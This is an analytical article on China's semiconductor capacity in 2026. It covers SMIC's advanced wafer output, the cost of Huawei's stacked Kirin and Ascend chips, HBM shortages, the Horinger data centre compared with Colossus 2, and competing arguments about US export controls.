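### How many advanced chips China can make

Two days before the Mate 90 launch, Richard Yu told reporters that advanced chip capacity "remains very limited in China" and that Huawei's AI chips use the same capacity, AsiaOne reported. SMIC does not publish its output of 7 nm-class chips, and outside estimates differ widely.

Sources told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in February 2026 that China was making fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips, presumably per month. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), the goal was 100,000 within one to two years, and some sources mentioned another 500,000 by 2030.

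3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives much higher projections for SMIC alone: 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. These figures are for capacity, which can be well above actual output while a factory is still getting new machines to work, and they may include SMIC's older 14 nm process. Yu's complaint is more consistent with Nikkei's figure.

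China had planned to have more capacity by now. According to TrendForce, the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC would double its 7 nm capacity in 2026. The newspaper also reported that three new plants for Huawei's AI chips, due to open by the end of 2026, could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. Yu's remarks a year later suggest that the expansion was late or too small.

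SMIC's record profits do not show how well its advanced production is going. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that quarterly revenue first passed $3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity. AnySilicon puts that capacity at about 1.1 million wafers a month, counted in the older 8-inch size. Advanced chips are made on 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so Nikkei's 20,000 wafers would be about 4% of SMIC's capacity even if SMIC made all of them.

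### What stacking costs in wafers

Stacking makes the shortage worse because every Kirin 9050 Pro needs two dies. Huawei does not publish its yields, but the research group Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of Kirin 9020 dies work. The table uses the same defect rate for three other Huawei chips, including the company's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950. The results are rough estimates that ignore losses in bonding and packaging.

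| Chip | Silicon | Share that works | Finished chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 Pro | One die of 140 mm² | 69% of dies | About 310 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | Two dies of 121 mm², bonded as whole wafers | 53% of pairs | About 140 |
| Ascend 950 | Two dies of about 400 mm², side by side | 35% of dies | About 25 |

The Ascend's dies are large, but Huawei can test them first and package only the good ones, which it cannot do with the Kirin's bonded wafers.

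On these assumptions, ten million Kirin 9050 Pros would take about 72,000 wafers, while ten million Kirin 9030 Pros would take about 32,000. If China makes 20,000 advanced wafers a month, the stacked 9050 Pros would use 30% of a year's output.

Little is publicly known about costs. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for comparable 7 nm and 5 nm-class production, and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. SMIC has probably improved its yields since then. But its N+3 process needs more patterning steps than N+2, and bonding adds further to the cost of the stacked Kirin.

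### Sharing SMIC's process with Hua Hong

The Chinese government is trying to get more factories to make advanced chips. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong only because the government told it to. SMIC has reason to be reluctant, since it is giving its best technology to a competitor.

The licence makes China's chip supply harder to cut off. Ahmad and Wagner point out that sanctions against SMIC alone become less effective once staff at other factories know how to run its processes. They expect Chinese AI chip designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head to benefit as well.

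A licence does not provide the machines, though, and Washington has reportedly moved to keep American equipment out of two Hua Hong plants. Hua Hong also had no spare capacity to convert, because it was running at 102.8% of its rated capacity that summer, according to TrendForce's *China’s Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026).

### Which phones get the chip

Huawei has reserved the Kirin 9050 Pro for its most expensive phones. In the Mate 90 series, the standard model starts at 5,999 yuan and the Pro model at 6,999, but the cheapest version with the new chip costs 9,999. That is 2,000 yuan more than the same version of the previous model. Higher memory prices explain part of the increase, so the price difference does not show what the processor costs.

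No sales figure for phones with the Kirin 9050 Pro appears to be public. The Mate XT 2 probably accounts for a small share of these phones, because the Chinese market for folding phones was only about 10 million units in 2025, and most had one hinge.

Huawei's wider phone business is growing quickly. It had 22.6% of the Chinese market in the second quarter of 2026, up from 18.1% a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Lin reports. From January to August, its shipments in China rose 13% while the market shrank 7%.

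That growth came before the stacked chip and was probably due more to cheaper phones. The average price of a Huawei phone in China fell by 14.7% to $628 in the second quarter, according to IDC, while the average for all brands rose by 11.3% to $543. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, so its supply of ordinary Kirin chips is large enough to support a major phone business. Yu said capacity for phone chips was still tight even though higher prices had held down sales.

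### AI chips and the memory they need

By the yield estimates above, each of Huawei's Ascend 950 AI chips uses as much wafer area as five or six Kirin 9050 Pros. Other Chinese designers want the same wafers. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) call SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate problem for China's AI chips than the ability to design them.

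Most advanced AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory dies placed next to the processor and connected to it by thousands of short wires. An AI model constantly reads large amounts of data, and with slower memory the processor would be idle much of the time.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the world's HBM, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks by then, but Epoch AI expects those to run out in 2026. CXMT has only just begun to mass-produce HBM. The table shows how Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026.

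| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips would therefore depend on foreign HBM. The smuggling figures are speculative because Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high sales at two distributors.

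Epoch AI measures computing power in units of one H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. By that measure, Huawei's 2026 output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its share would stay around 1% or lower until 2028.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory speed. By that measure, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output with Chinese HBM to rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Memory speed matters more than computing power for some AI work, such as generating text one word at a time.

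Epoch AI considers HBM the tightest limit on Ascend production, while Yu blamed chip factories. Both can be right, because the limit depends on the chip. By the earlier estimates, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 6 million Ascend 950s a year if SMIC made nothing else, so HBM is the more likely limit for the 950DT. The 950PR does not need HBM, and its output probably depends on how many wafers Huawei can get. Huawei's Eric Xu said in September that it could not meet Chinese demand for the Ascend 950 because of capacity constraints, which could refer to either problem.

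Making Ascend chips in China has also reduced their processing power. Epoch AI estimates that the 910C has about three-quarters of the processing power of Nvidia's H100, and the newer Ascend 950 about half. Many of the 910C's logic dies reportedly came from TSMC, through a company that Epoch AI describes as a front for Huawei. The 950 relies much more on SMIC, and its two main dies are about 40% smaller than the 910C's, probably to improve the yield. However, the 950DT has faster memory, and the 950 can use simpler number formats that speed up some AI calculations.

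### Horinger and Colossus 2

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) compares Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world.

Huawei does not say how many AI chips Horinger contains, so Cottier and Bye estimated the number from satellite images:

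1. They counted and measured the cooling units on the buildings to work out how much heat each building could get rid of.
2. The chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so this showed how much power they could use.
3. Water vapour above the cooling towers and blurred fan blades suggested which buildings were operating.
4. Estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time suggested which chips each building had received.

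Horinger had an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips in operation, equal to about 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power. The 90% range for Horinger is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the upper figure is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

Horinger is growing slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) expects it to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

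China also trails in total computing power, which matters because comparing two sites could be misleading if China spread its chips over more places. Epoch AI estimates that all the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 will together have less computing power than Colossus 2 alone.

Huawei's newest chips are scarce. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for another planned site, a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of Epoch AI's estimate for 950DT production in 2026. Those chips would provide about as much computing power as Horinger has now.

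Horinger is also weaker evidence of independence than it looks. A teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. If Horinger's chips are similar, one of China's largest AI data centres runs mainly on foreign dies and memory. By contrast, SMIC very probably made both logic dies in the Kirin 9050 Pro.

### What a phone chip shows about AI chips

The Kirin 9050 Pro is good evidence that SMIC can make a commercial chip with its N+3 process, which Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950 to use too. It also shows that Huawei and its suppliers can bond two layers of working circuits, a technique Huawei hopes to use in future AI chips.

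The biggest difference between phone and AI dies is size. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but only about 1% would work with AI dies of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest size a factory can make. Huawei could use smaller AI dies, as it did in the Ascend 950, but would then need more of them in each package.

Heat is another problem, because a phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts while an AI chip uses hundreds. Large dies are also harder to align, and they bend more as they warm up.

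Huawei's plans reflect these difficulties. Its roadmap includes stacked logic in Kirin phone chips every year from 2026, but not in an Ascend chip until the Ascend 990 in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack dies in 2028, using a much denser TSMC process.

AI chips also have to work together in groups of thousands. Huawei is strong here because of its long experience with networks. It plans to ship a system in late 2026 that links up to 8,192 Ascend chips. A larger system can make up for weaker chips, but only if the software keeps most of the data traffic between chips that are close together.

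Huawei's AI software is less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that the software for Chinese chips is often unstable and poorly documented, so Chinese developers prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that DeepSeek delayed a model by trying to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips. More recently, Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and to train some, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The Kirin provides almost no evidence about the quality of Huawei's AI software, since it runs different software and works alone rather than in a cluster.

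### The case that export controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the US export controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had encouraged Chinese competitors. He has an obvious interest in selling chips to China, but his argument does not depend on it. It has three premises:

1. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have kept buying foreign chips and machines.
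2. The controls moved many of those orders to Chinese suppliers.
3. Those orders helped Chinese suppliers improve faster than state support alone would have done.

There is strong evidence that Chinese companies would have kept buying chips abroad if the United States had let them. Huawei had TSMC make its chips until US restrictions stopped this, and Epoch AI says that Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

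Orders have also moved to Chinese suppliers, partly because of the controls. Customers in China accounted for 90.2% of SMIC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up from 84.1% a year earlier. James argues that US sanctions have given SMIC a captive market for AI chips. But Beijing also presses companies to buy Chinese products, and the revenue figures do not show how much each contributed.

It is hardest to establish whether the controls made Chinese suppliers improve faster, because nobody can observe what China would have done without them. China set up the Big Fund in 2014 and launched Made in China 2025 in 2015, several years before the US listed Huawei. Design software is the best example in support of the idea that the controls sped up progress. Ahmad and Wagner say that losing access to Western tools forced Huawei, SMIC and Chinese universities to build their own.

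Even if the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking, lifting them would not necessarily slow it down. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, cites unnamed industry observers who call the move to Chinese chips "irreversible" whether the United States tightens or relaxes its rules. Chinese state media have a reason to promote this view, but it is also true that a company that has lost its foreign supplier overnight has good reason to keep a Chinese one.

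### The case that export controls keep China behind

Supporters of the controls argue that the controls keep China from getting certain things it needs for advanced chips, and that China cannot make up for the lack by producing more.

The lack of machines has its clearest effect on SMIC's N+3 process, which needs costlier patterning than TSMC's N6 to reach a similar density. The lack of HBM affects AI chips even more directly, because Huawei's 2026 output still depends partly on HBM stockpiled before the controls.

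US export controls clearly reduced the performance of Huawei's phone chips, even if they did not cause the weakness of China's factories. In 2020, Huawei was using TSMC's 5 nm process at the same time as Apple. Six years later, its newest phone chip uses processes that are less dense than that one. SMIC was already several years behind TSMC in 2020 and would probably still be behind without the controls.

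Whether China could compensate for weaker chips by making more of them depends on whether one counts chips that use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that even a hundredfold increase in AI chip production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That seems too pessimistic for Huawei's total output, because Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 imply that Nvidia's output is about 26 times Huawei's. But if Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates that the ratio would be nearly 200, and the council's claim then looks about right.

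Even a much larger supply of Chinese memory would not soon close Huawei's gap with Nvidia in computing power. In an optimistic scenario for 2030 from Epoch AI, China processes 18 times as many wafers for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12% to 18% of the computing power that Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

Some restricted parts have reached China despite the controls, including the TSMC dies and smuggled memory in Ascend chips. This weakens the claim that China cannot get what it needs, but the amounts have been too small to overturn it. The council estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, a newer model than the H100, would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If that is right, the controls on finished chips still matter a great deal.

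### Where both sides can be right

Both arguments can be true, because one is about how quickly Chinese companies replace foreign products and the other is about how China's chips compare with the best available elsewhere. The controls can bring SMIC more customers while keeping its chips expensive and scarce.

The main disagreement is over what the controls are for. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another American think tank, argues that they are mainly meant to limit China's AI computing power, not its chip industry as such. Lennart Heim made a similar point in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese AI models to match American ones that year, but thought America's much larger stock of chips would give it a lasting advantage. By this standard, Huawei's phones matter little, and the controls are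 working as long as China has far less computing power than America.

Ahmad and Wagner think Chinese chips could matter strategically even if they don't match TSMC's, as long as they are good enough for phones, networks, security-sensitive work and running AI models. Huawei's chips are already good enough for phones, since its share of the Chinese market has grown while its processors were years behind Apple's.

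If the next few years of AI development are decisive, a large American lead until 2030 could be worth the loss of Chinese customers. If the contest lasts for decades, the United States may regret having given Chinese suppliers a protected market, because it loses leverage with each foreign machine or program they replace.
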